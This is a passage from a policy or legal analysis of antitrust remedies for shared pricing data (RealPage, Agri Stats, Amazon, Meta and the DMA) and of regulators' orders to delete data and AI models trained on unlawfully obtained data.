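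A better clause would bar nonpublic data from runtime, no matter who entered it. Simply adding Owner Inputted Data to the runtime ban would have stopped landlords from entering even advertised rents, because the term covers any data about a competitor's building.

The decree defines a Subject Property as one for which pricing software provides recommendations, and an Unaffiliated Property as one with a different owner from a Subject Property. The natural reading is that the Subject Property is the single building the software is pricing at that moment, and every other owner's building is unaffiliated. The Institute points out that the term could also mean all the buildings that use the software. In that case, only buildings outside the system would be unaffiliated, and RealPage could keep using every client's current data to price every other client's flats.

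The Institute itself thinks the natural reading is better, and the text strongly supports it. The decree defines Unaffiliated Property Data as data belonging to the owners of "multiple Subject Properties that together constitute Unaffiliated Properties". If no Subject Property could be unaffiliated, no data would fit that definition and the runtime ban would forbid nothing. The rules on surrogate data would also make little sense, since there would be no reason to make RealPage get records from another city if it could freely use those from next door. Under the decree, the court must also interpret the text in line with its purpose of restoring competition, and may enforce a reasonably specific clause even if the wording isn't perfectly clear.

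The same definition may also have a gap that the Institute doesn't raise. It covers only data belonging to owners of Subject Properties. A landlord who sets rents by hand but uses RealPage's benchmarking service to compare its buildings with others might own no Subject Property, so the runtime ban, read literally, seems not to cover its data. A court would probably read the clause more broadly, but "any other owner's nonpublic data" would have been shorter and safer.

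The Institute has good reason to worry about wording. In 2020 the department had to ask a court to clarify and strengthen its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster, though it had considered the terms clear. The settlement barred Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, from threatening venues with the loss of concerts if they chose another ticket seller. Live Nation maintained that telling a venue it might get fewer concerts was not a threat.

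RealPage can train on current, local data as long as it is public, such as government vacancy statistics or monthly rental figures from the property website Zillow. The Institute fears that RealPage will combine this public data with its clients' year-old confidential data and end up with much the same models as before.

The geographic rule makes this harder than the Institute suggests. It bars any model trained on rivals' confidential data from identifying local effects, apparently even if the local information comes from a public source. But nothing in the decree clearly prevents RealPage from training one model on confidential data from the whole country and another on public data from a single city, then combining their results at runtime. It is also unclear whether a local vacancy rate counts as a geographic effect when the model receives only the number and no place name.

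The Institute wonders why RealPage would accept limits that make its forecasts worse, and suggests that the company may know a way around them. RealPage's lawyer gave a different explanation, that the decree confirms the legality of changes the company had already made or planned. Both explanations could be true, because a company that has already redesigned its product knows which restrictions it can accept.

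If the limits do work, they may also make the software slower to cut rents in a slump, because it can't learn from recent local data.

The Institute's most serious objection is that RealPage could help landlords raise rents together even if none of them shared confidential data. Suppose that rents in a city are $2,000 and RealPage recommends an arbitrary increase of 20 percent to every client. Each landlord knows that its competitors have probably received the same advice, so it can reject the recommended $2,400, charge $2,200 and feel fairly safe from being undercut. If every landlord does this, rents rise by 10 percent even though nobody has shared a confidential figure or accepted the recommendation. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which also campaigns against monopolies, made the point more bluntly in Common Dreams: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still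 price fixing!"

The decree would hinder this scheme but not forbid it. RealPage couldn't reward landlords for following its advice, and each landlord's daily limit might spread the increase over several weeks. The ban on shared synthetic curves removes one way of giving competitors the same formula. But no clause requires the software to maximise each client's profit separately, or to ignore what an increase would do for its other clients. This omission is the decree's main weakness, because a shared pricing rule was half of what the department alleged.

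### The department's reply

In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May, the Justice Department said it had received eight comments on the RealPage settlement, had considered them carefully and still supported the judgment it had proposed. The court approved the judgment within days.

The Institute had also asked the department to keep watching rents in the cities named in the complaint and to reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level. The decree allows for this. For five years after entry, the department can ask the court for further measures, and it need only show a reasonable probability that the judgment did not fully repair the harm. It can use rents to show this, without proving which data RealPage used, as it would have to for a breach of the data rules.

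## Setting limits on age, detail and sharing in other competition cases

The RealPage decree makes the company wait 12 months before it trains on rivals' confidential data. Other cases have led to very different limits. Agri Stats, an Indiana company that sells reports on the meat industry, agreed in May 2026 to use data at least 45 days old on average. Several landlords that used RealPage's software accepted bans on competitors' nonpublic data of any age. In Europe, Amazon promised to keep its independent sellers' data away from its own retail business, and Germany ordered Facebook not to combine users' data from different sources without their consent. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has since made both restrictions general duties for the largest platforms.

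| Order or law | How old must the data be? | Do averages escape the limit? | Who may see or use the data? | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage decree | 12 months for training; no age is enough at runtime | No | The building's owner | Yes |
| Agri Stats judgment (proposed) | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | No, and most cost and output data may appear only as averages or totals | Anyone who buys the reports | No separate rule |
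| Landlords' judgments | No age is enough | No | The building's owner and managers | Yes, but a landlord's own software may pool some data |
| Amazon commitments; DMA Article 6(2) | No age is enough | No | The platform, but not to compete with its sellers | Only as a form of "use" |
| German Facebook order; DMA Article 5(2) | No age is enough without consent | The rules concern individuals' data | Each service, for its own users | Only as a form of combining or use |

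### Agri Stats and the meat processors

Chicken, pork and turkey processors sent Agri Stats data straight from their accounting systems. Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to a common format and sold them back as reports on prices, costs, output and profits. According to the government's complaint in the Federal Register (2026), Agri Stats refused to sell these reports to grocers, restaurants, farmers or workers. An employee turned down one restaurant group, asking it to imagine opening a negotiation with Tyson, a large processor, by quoting Tyson's profits.

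The sales reports were the most harmful. If six processors sold the same pack of chicken breasts, one of them might learn from a report that it ranked fifth on price, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average price. That processor could then raise its price with little risk, because its customers would find few cheaper suppliers.

Marc Rysman, an economist and the U.S. Department of Justice's expert, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed to be low as to cut one that they showed to be high. In a competitive market, the two should happen about equally often. After allowing for other causes, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when private lawsuits led Agri Stats to suspend its reports on those meats. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats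 began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped. These effects are far larger than the 1.4 percent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for rents. But they come from the government's expert, the pork and turkey figures are upper limits, and the parties settled before a trial could test them.

The proposed judgment, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed on 7 May 2026, is stricter about prices than about anything else. Agri Stats would have to end its sales reports and could not report prices, even as anonymous averages. It could hold sales data only to calculate profit figures and to show each processor its own numbers. A subsidiary, Express Markets, could keep selling national chicken prices because, the Justice Department explained, its reports are less detailed and anyone can buy them.

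Agri Stats may continue to report on costs, output and labour, mostly as industry totals, averages, or averages for each quarter of the industry. It may no longer name the participants, rank them or reveal how many there are. The Justice Department accepts that such benchmarking can help a less efficient firm improve, but says quick imitation also weakens the incentive to innovate. In Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), Agri Stats' president credits the reports with helping chicken producers expand and cut costs.

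### What 45 days and three processors achieve

The 45-day rule works by calendar month. Agri Stats can't publish February's data until 1 April, when the oldest figures are 59 days old and the newest 32, an average of 45.5. But its monthly reports already used data 30 to 60 days old, so the rule changes little for them. It mainly affects the weekly reports, which used to contain data 6 to 13 days old.

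Production decisions have to be at least 90 days old because they reveal future supply. Even that may be too short for the judgment's example, the placing of breeder chicks. A breeder hen starts to lay at about 24 weeks, her eggs take three weeks to hatch, and the chicks need six or seven weeks to reach market weight. A placement from 90 days ago can therefore still help predict supply between four and five months from now, so the 90-day limit doesn't follow from how long a chicken takes to produce. An industry total may add little, though, because the US Department of Agriculture also publishes national placement figures.

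The limits on detail are also weaker than they look. In most reports an average must include at least three processors, none with more than 70 percent of the data. Suppose three processors have 70, 20 and 10 percent of output and costs of 50, 40 and 60 cents a pound. The weighted average is 49 cents. The second processor knows its own cost and probably has a good idea of the market shares, so it can take itself out of the average:

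(49 − 0.2 × 40) ÷ 0.8 = 51.25 cents

That is within 1.25 cents of the largest rival's true cost. A 50 percent cap, which the judgment applies to new product categories at Express Markets, would have hidden more.

The three-processor minimum also applies only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in their segment. For smaller reports, the judgment bars only data from a single company, so an average of two companies' figures seems to be allowed. Either company could work out the other's figure exactly. Hiding the number of participants makes this harder, but processors in a concentrated industry can often guess who is in a report. The drafters could have applied the minimum to every report.

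Agri Stats must now sell most of its reports to anyone, at no more than the average price it charges processors with a single plant. This is meant to help grocers and restaurant chains bargain with processors that know more than they do, but it doesn't reduce what the processors learn about each other. Open sale is therefore useful alongside limits on age and detail, but a poor substitute for them.

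### The criticism of the Agri Stats settlement

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the settlement "a slap on the wrist". One of its objections is that Agri Stats may continue to issue sales reports. Paragraph IV.A.1 ends those reports, but the objection has some merit because Agri Stats may still sell a profit analysis that uses sales data and includes a measure of how sales affect profits. It may also tell a processor which quarter of the industry it falls in. A processor in the bottom quarter on that measure could reasonably suspect that its prices are low, much as it could when it was ranked fifth out of six.

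The group also points out that processors remain free to post sensitive information on a website. This is true because the judgment binds only Agri Stats and those who act with it. However, a processor that posts its prices also shows them to its customers, and competitors who coordinate through public announcements can still break antitrust law.

Consultants are a harder problem. Agri Stats' staff advised competing processors, sometimes several at once, and an executive at the pork processor Smithfield summed up their advice as "Just raise your price." The consultants are still allowed to meet processors but not to give advice based on pricing information. The American Prospect (2026) asks whether a government lawyer will sit in on the meetings, and notes that a consultant can hint at a price by talking about inventory.

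The judgment partly addresses this by denying the account managers access to sales data. A monitor can check who opened a database far more easily than what two people said in conversation. But the account managers can still see data on output and costs, and access records won't show what they suggested based on it.

Critics also wanted a court to rule on whether Agri Stats had broken the law, to deter similar businesses. The settlement provides no such ruling, but it secures restrictions without the risk of losing at trial. Agri Stats has had to comply with them since 18 May, when the court entered a preliminary order before deciding whether to approve the judgment. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that chicken buyers negotiated a separate class settlement that would end some sales reports and market forecasts.

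### Why landlords accepted a total ban

The Justice Department has also settled with five property managers that used RealPage: Cortland, Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle. As written, these settlements are stricter than RealPage's own. In its case against Cortland, the department alleged that landlords could achieve any legitimate purpose of pricing software without sharing confidential data. If that is right, there is no reason to let them use such data, however old it is.

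The training rules depend on who makes the software. A landlord that buys a program must choose one whose model hasn't learned from nonpublic data from anyone but the owner of the building it prices. A landlord with its own program has more freedom. Under the judgment that the U.S. Department of Justice proposed in December 2025, LivCor may train its supply and demand models on data from all the buildings it serves, even those with different owners, as long as it leaves out rents, discounts, occupancy and other pricing terms. It could therefore train on data about last week's apartment visits, whereas RealPage has to wait a year to use such data from competing owners.

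Cortland accepted the same kind of rule for its own software, as did Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats and has a program called RaMI. The U.S. Department of Justice will let Willow Bridge license RaMI to other landlords under similar restrictions, hoping to give RealPage more competition. Pinnacle's settlement, which the department filed in September 2026, focuses on software from outside vendors.

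But for at least two of the landlords, the total ban is optional. Paragraph IV.D of the *Final Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina lets Greystar use any product that meets the terms of RealPage's decree, despite the judgment's stricter earlier rules. Greystar manages over 820,000 flats, according to Courthouse News Service's *Greystar agrees to stop price-fixing but renters left out of deal*. Since the court approved the RealPage decree in May, Greystar has been free to price those flats with models trained on competitors' year-old data. LivCor's judgment has the same exception and extends it to LivCor's own software.

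The exception is justified on practical grounds, because without it the landlords that settled could not have used a product that the court had approved for everyone else. But it also means that the department's more lenient data rule replaces its strictest one. A drafter who considers the strict rule necessary should put it in the vendor's order, because a vendor can't easily run one model for the landlords that settled and another for everyone else.

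The landlords' settlements are stronger than RealPage's decree on one important point. Greystar may not ask competitors for confidential data or use what they tell it to set rents, whether it gets the data by phone, in a meeting or through a shared spreadsheet. The RealPage exception doesn't affect this ban. If the six neighbouring landlords who ring each other every Monday included Greystar, it would be in breach as soon as it typed in the others' vacancies. The other five might be RealPage clients that haven't settled, so this ban wouldn't bind them.

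A flat ban is simpler to enforce than RealPage's age limits. An inspector who finds another owner's signed rents in the pricing code has found a breach, and needn't ask when the lease ended or which of three models used the data. The definition of public data can still be hard to apply. In Willow Bridge's settlement, the Justice Department added that selling information by subscription doesn't, on its own, make it nonpublic. A data company that sold last week's signed rents to any paying subscriber might cite this clause to argue that the rents were public, and the inspector would have to decide how open the service was.

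States and renters obtained money through the same litigation. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to follow nearly identical data limits within their borders, under the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026). A court has approved a class settlement that will pay renters nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

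### Matching the limit to the market

The age at which data becomes harmless depends mainly on how long prices stay in effect. In the Agri Stats case, the U.S. Department of Justice said that information several months old may still be current if buyers and sellers renew contracts only every six months or every year. Most American leases run for 12 months, so a 45-day minimum would let a landlord see rents that tenants will keep paying for another ten months. A year is a more sensible minimum.

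The same reasoning doesn't justify a 45-day limit for meat prices, some of which also last for months under contract. The judgment avoids this problem by barring Agri Stats from reporting prices at all. The 45-day limit applies to costs and output, where newer figures are more useful for improving a plant.

Averages hide less about each competitor when there are few of them. An average across three meat processors can reveal much more about the largest than an average across 300 apartment buildings reveals about any one building. But even an average across many competitors can contribute to the harm if it comes from a shared view of the market rather than from watching a particular rival. RealPage's software could recommend higher rents across a city without telling any landlord which building was full, and this is a good reason to bar averages as well.

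Some buyers are also more likely than others to pay for market data. A supermarket chain can buy a report and use it to bargain with its suppliers, but a tenant looking for one flat is unlikely to subscribe to vacancy statistics. Selling RealPage's data to the public would therefore mostly inform landlords.

### When a platform already holds the data

Amazon could learn about its competitors directly, because it runs the marketplace where independent sellers do business and also sells goods there itself. In 2020 the European Commission objected that sellers' non-public data flowed into the automated systems that Amazon's retail business used to decide what to offer and at what price. A seller might take the risk of introducing a new umbrella, and Amazon could then see the sales figures and stock a similar one.

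In the commitments that the Commission made binding in December 2022, Amazon promised that for five years its retail business would not use such data. The promise covers software and employees, own-label and branded goods, and information such as revenue, shipments, stock levels and visits to a product's page. It also covers aggregated data, which makes sense because Amazon gains almost as much from learning that umbrellas are selling well as from learning which sellers they come from, whereas a meat processor watching for price cuts wants to know which rival made them.

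Amazon still needs the data to run the marketplace, so the restriction has to separate divisions of the same company. A trustee can check which employees and systems have access, but it is harder to follow the data once a shared system has processed it. Suppose the warehouse division forecasts demand from everyone's sales and the retail division uses the forecast. The sellers' data then influences retail decisions even though no retail employee has opened a seller's file. The commitments cover data derived from sellers' activities, but someone still has to trace the forecast back to its sources. If this reveals a breach, the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10 percent of its annual turnover without having to prove the original competition case.

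In 2019, Germany's Federal Cartel Office barred Facebook from adding data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites to its users' profiles without their voluntary consent. Facebook had required people to accept the combining of their data to use the social network. Under the decision, each service could go on collecting data. If a user refused to let Facebook combine it, the data would stay with the service that had collected it, and the user could still use Facebook.

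Facebook challenged the order, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a competition authority may consider breaches of privacy law when it judges whether a dominant company has abused its position. The company, by then called Meta, withdrew its appeal in October 2024, more than five years after the order. Litigation caused part of the delay, but the Office also had to negotiate over account settings, cookie choices and notices to users, because the effectiveness of a consent rule depends on how the choice is presented.

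The DMA avoids some of this delay because the Commission doesn't have to prove in each case that a particular use of data harmed competition. Its duties have applied since March 2024 to companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business customers by using their non-public data, including aggregated data and whatever it can infer from their activities. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get consent before combining personal data from separate services or using it across them.

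In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2). Meta had let people choose either to pay for Facebook and Instagram without advertising or to let it combine their data for personalised advertising. The Commission thought Meta should also have offered them an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta had already introduced another version in November 2024, and in December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new choice from January 2026.

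By the end of 2025, the Commission had not fined any company under Article 6(2). This may be partly because outsiders cannot easily see what data Amazon's retail analysts and software access, whereas anyone with an account can inspect a consent screen.

### State laws on shared pricing programs

New York and California focus less on the type of data and more on competitors' use of a shared program. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies to rental software with a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, supply figures or lease dates from two or more owners, processes them, including by training an algorithm, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on those recommendations. The law doesn't distinguish confidential data from public data, or old leases from new ones, so software that satisfies the federal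 RealPage decree could still be illegal in New York.

Because the ban also covers software that uses public data, a violation is easier to prove. The state has to show what the software does and that the landlord knew or ignored it, but doesn't have to work out which records were secret. But the law may also stop landlords from using public information to cut rents in a slump. RealPage argues in its constitutional challenge that the ban restricts speech, even when the advice is based on public rents.

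California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends, but sharing the method isn't illegal in itself. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove the agreement or coercion at trial, which may be harder than checking whether a database contains prohibited data.

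AB 325 could cover a shared pricing rule that uses only public data, which a ban on confidential data would not. It is less suited to programs that learn separately not to undercut each other. If two sellers ask the same language model for prices, and each gives it the other's posted prices, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But if neither has agreed to anything or coerced anyone, they have probably not broken this law.

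## Ordering the deletion of data and of models trained on it

The competition orders deal mainly with what a company does next, and even RealPage doesn't have to destroy its old models. Privacy regulators have sometimes gone further. Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Deleting only the data would have left those models in use, as with the invented rent company's formula.

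### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The first of these orders, in November 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that profiled American voters. In 2014 the firm and a British affiliate spent more than $500,000 on a personality survey that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher, ran through a Facebook app. Half the participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. The survey then included a promise that the app would not download their names or other identifying information, but the app collected their Facebook IDs.

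Kogan used the participants' answers and Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the participants' friends, who had not answered any questions. According to Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the app gathered data on 250,000 to 270,000 participants and 50 to 65 million friends.

The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to delete these profiles, along with every algorithm, equation or other piece of work that had "originated, in whole or in part" from the Facebook data. If the order had covered only the profiles, the firm could still have scored any voter whose likes it could obtain. Once the order took effect, the firm had 10 days to delete everything and 30 days to confirm this under oath. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data.

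Later orders kept the phrase "in whole or in part" but varied in how much they covered:

| Company | Data | Alleged wrong | Models to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles | False promise about identifiable data | Any that came even partly from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos and videos | Misleading users about face recognition and deletion | Any developed even partly with app users' biometric data |
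| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Children's personal and health data | No valid parental consent | Any that used the illegally collected data |
| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | Home security videos | Unlawful review by staff and contractors | Those Ring could reasonably identify, if deletion was feasible |
| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | Children's voice recordings | Keeping recordings and misleading parents about deletion | None, but limits on future training |
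| Rite Aid, 2024 | Photos and videos of shoppers | Biased face recognition that flagged innocent people | Any that came even partly from the images |

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the company said it would apply face recognition only if users switched it on, but it gave that choice only to users in a few places. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

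The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those people's photos. Within 90 days, it had to delete its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face, unless the person had consented. By the same deadline, it had to destroy every model developed even partly with biometric data from Ever's users. This clause has no exception for consent, so Everalbum would have had to destroy even a model trained only on the photos of willing users. A narrower clause would have been fairer to the company, but the FTC would then have had to find out whose photos were used to train each model.

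Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who had dissented from the YouTube settlement, called the clause on models an "important course correction". Facebook had also kept its algorithms when it paid $5 billion in a privacy case.

In 2022 the government used nearly the same clause against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app offered weight management to children as young as eight. According to the FTC (2022), WW could keep a child's data if a parent later consented, but it had to destroy any models built with the illegally collected data. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department.

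The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) against Ring, which makes home security cameras, is weaker. Ring's staff and contractors had watched and labelled customers' videos for research. Ring had to destroy only the models it could reasonably identify as products of this work. It could keep even those if deletion was "technically infeasible", as long as its chief executive explained why under oath. Limiting deletion to identifiable models favours companies with poor records, because a company that never logged which videos trained which model will identify fewer models to destroy.

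Amazon, which bought Ring in 2018, also settled a case in 2023 about its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the FTC's *Complaint for a Civil Case*, Alexa kept recordings of adults and children indefinitely by default, and Amazon used them to improve the product for everyone. But the settlement left Alexa's existing models alone. As Wilf-Townsend points out, it only barred Amazon from creating or improving products in the future with recordings that it was supposed to delete. The FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order* defines such products broadly, including predictions drawn from the recordings and any service that they improve. The FTC may have accepted this narrower remedy because destroying the voice models would have disabled a product in millions of homes.

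The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly matched customers with suspects. The FTC objected to how the company used the technology as well as how it handled the images. By January 2025 the agency had imposed similar deletion clauses on Avast, X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, which sold browsing or location data.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

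A more recent case ended differently. In 2014 Clarifai, a face recognition company, asked the dating site OkCupid for data. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million users' photos with location and demographic data, although its privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing. It didn't tell the users or limit how Clarifai could use the data. The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match then spent years concealing the transfer and tried to obstruct the investigation.

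The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a settlement filed on 30 March 2026, bars the two companies for 20 years from misrepresenting their privacy practices and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It doesn't require anyone to delete data or models. It also imposes no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for this kind of violation, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) explains.

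Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April, it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place."

An Everalbum-style clause would have had little effect on OkCupid, because the models belonged to Clarifai. To be sure of reaching the models, the FTC would have had to bring a case against Clarifai, which it didn't accuse of wrongdoing. The FTC could at least have required OkCupid to demand the photos back. The settlement imposes no deletion duty that the FTC could enforce if Clarifai has kept a copy, and the public has only Clarifai's word on whether it has.

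The case suggests that the FTC now treats model deletion as optional, even when a company has fed private photos to a face recogniser, but it is only one settlement, and the defendant didn't own the models. However, The Next Web reports that it was the agency's first privacy case of this type under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson. The last model deletion orders in Wilf-Townsend's survey date from 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration.

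### The legal basis

No American statute mentions model deletion, and no court had ruled on it when Wilf-Townsend published his survey in 2025. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, and the later companies settled. Phillips relied on the FTC's general power to stop deceptive practices and on Supreme Court decisions that let the agency write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations. His opinion describes the clause on algorithms but doesn't justify it separately.

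In 2021 the Supreme Court held that one of the FTC's main powers to seek injunctions doesn't let it recover a company's past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion is still allowed, because it involves no payment and only prevents future use. The company therefore keeps whatever the model has already earned. If Clarifai trained its models soon after it received the photos, the models had probably lost most of their value by 2026.

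Copyright law gives courts a more specific power to order the destruction of articles that can be used to make infringing copies. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models on this basis in its 2023 lawsuit, but courts don't have to grant such requests.

### The "no bad bytes" problem

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item is enough to require the destruction of an entire model. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009 percent of the total. If training on those works had been unlawful, the FTC's usual wording would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model could translate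 and write code about as well without having been trained on them.

FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after an established remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. But disgorgement normally covers only the profit that came from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend also worries about private lawsuits. If a company could lose its main asset for unlawfully using one 500-word blog post, the post's author could demand a settlement far larger than any loss they had suffered.

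He proposes that a judge begin by estimating roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the judge should consider these questions:

- *Culpability.* Did the company know that it was breaking the law or ignore repeated warnings, or did it rely in good faith on a supplier?
- *Balance of hardships.* Would deletion hurt the company, its customers and the public much more than the model's survival would hurt the people whose data it used?
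- *Alternatives.* Would a narrower order be enough, such as output filters, further training, a licence fee, or technical removal of the data's influence?

The balance of hardships comes partly from cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay the neighbour if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake.

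### Two invented cases

Suppose the company behind a photo app takes 2 million of its users' photos without permission. In one case, it trains a face recogniser on only those photos. In another, it sells them to a developer, who trains a general model on 4 billion images that include them.

| | Face recogniser | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful photos | 2 million | 2 million |
| All training images | 2 million | 4 billion |
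| Unlawful share | 100% | 0.05% |
| Value of the model | $5 million | $200 million |
| Value from the unlawful photos, if proportional | $5 million | $100,000 |

The company could not have built its face recogniser without the photos, so it should have to destroy the recogniser and start again with photos of people who consent.

Deleting the general model would destroy $200 million of value to remove a gain of about $100,000, so the decision depends on the other factors. If the app company had guaranteed that its users consented, and the model can't identify or reproduce anyone's face, a court should probably let the developer keep the model. The developer could delete its copies of the photos, pay for having used them and leave them out of its next model.

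Suppose instead that the developer's lawyers had warned it three times about the photos, and that the model can reproduce some of them. If people try 10,000 times a month to extract a private photo and a filter stops 99 percent of the attempts, the model still outputs a private photo 100 times a month. A court could reasonably order the developer to destroy the model and train a new one without the photos, despite the cost.

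The $100,000 is the least reliable number in the table, because a small share of the data can account for a large share of an ability. If the 2 million photos were the only clear, labelled faces in the collection, they might provide nearly all of the model's skill at recognising people. The court could then order the developer to disable only face recognition. The remedy would be simpler still if the developer had trained the model lawfully and used the photos only for fine-tuning, because the developer could destroy the fine-tuned version and go back to the earlier one.

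### The case for strict deletion

Supporters of strict deletion argue that a company usually wants data to build something with it, so a company that loses the data but keeps the model still has most of what it wanted.

Deterrence requires larger penalties when regulators miss many violations. If they catch one company in four, a developer that gains $100,000 from unlawful photos, and must only pay back that gain if caught, can expect to lose $25,000. A $400,000 penalty would raise the expected loss to $100,000, equal to the gain. Because that penalty is only a five-hundredth of the general model's $200 million value, poor detection justifies a larger fine but not the destruction of the model.

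By the same calculation, deletion may be too lenient for the face recogniser. If the company faces a one-in-four chance of losing a $5 million product, it loses $1.25 million on average, so it still has good reason to take the risk. Regulators need to be able to add a fine, as they could in the Kurbo case but not in OkCupid's.

Fines don't stop continuing harm, however. A model can reveal private information from its training data, and it can also infer sensitive facts, such as someone's health or sexual orientation, about people whose data it never contained. Those people may not know they have a claim. The continuing harm is a good reason to delete even a valuable model if narrower measures fail. But if the company has already released the weights, ordering it to delete the model won't recover other people's copies.

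A company can also use an old model to produce training data for a new one, so it may keep some of the benefit after deleting the old model and its data. Cambridge Analytica's order probably covers such a successor, because the new model would have "originated" partly from the Facebook data. It is less clear whether Everalbum's order does, since the company could argue that it developed the successor using the old model's output and not anyone's biometric data. A drafter should mention successors explicitly.

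A strict rule is also easier to apply, because no one has to work out what each part of the data contributed. But Wilf-Townsend notes that it is riskier when a public agency seeks deletion than when a private plaintiff does. If a model is worth more to the company than its destruction is to the plaintiff, the company can pay the plaintiff not to enforce the order. An agency can't easily accept money to let a company keep using an unlawful model, so it should be more certain that deletion is worth the cost.

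Christina Lee, another legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy should match the harm. It did in Everalbum's case, because the company had built its models from photos it got by misleading people. Rite Aid's face recognition system harmed customers mainly by producing false matches. Destroying the models derived from their photos wouldn't have stopped the company from buying another inaccurate system trained on other people's faces. The FTC also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which dealt with the harm more directly.

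The FTC's practice is less rigid than the usual wording of its orders. It accepted an exception for Ring and left Alexa's models in place, but it has never published a rule for when a company may keep its models. Under a sensible rule, the FTC would presume that a model should be deleted if unlawful data provides most of its value, and would apply Wilf-Townsend's test to other models.

### European practice

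European regulators can also order a company to erase a model, as a last resort. The FTC's clauses depend on which data went into the model, while the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion gives great weight to whether personal data remains in it. Like the bank's lending model, the invented face recogniser might therefore escape deletion in Europe if nothing about any identifiable person could be learned from its weights.

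The opinion also covers companies that adopt someone else's model. If the model still contains personal data, they should make an appropriate check on whether its developer broke the law. A similar duty in the United States would have given Clarifai's customers a reason to ask where its photos came from.

The best-known European cases have focused on data and future training. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of photos it collected from the web. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete data on people in their countries. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024.

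These orders have been hard to enforce because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. In 2023 France added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had not shown that it had complied. Britain's regulator also issued a fine and a deletion order, which a tribunal overturned in 2023. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction in October 2025 and sent the case back. Even a cooperative company would find it difficult to delete only the data of one country's residents, since a photo rarely shows where the person in it lives.

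Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 to stop the social network X from training its AI model Grok on Europeans' public posts. X undertook to stop using the posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September, when X made this undertaking permanent. The undertaking did not cover versions of Grok already trained on those posts. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

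The same regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after improving its notices and making it easier for users to object, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Because the regulator intervened before the training began, users could keep their posts out of the model by objecting, and nobody had to decide whether the model should be destroyed.

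## Removing the influence of data while keeping the model

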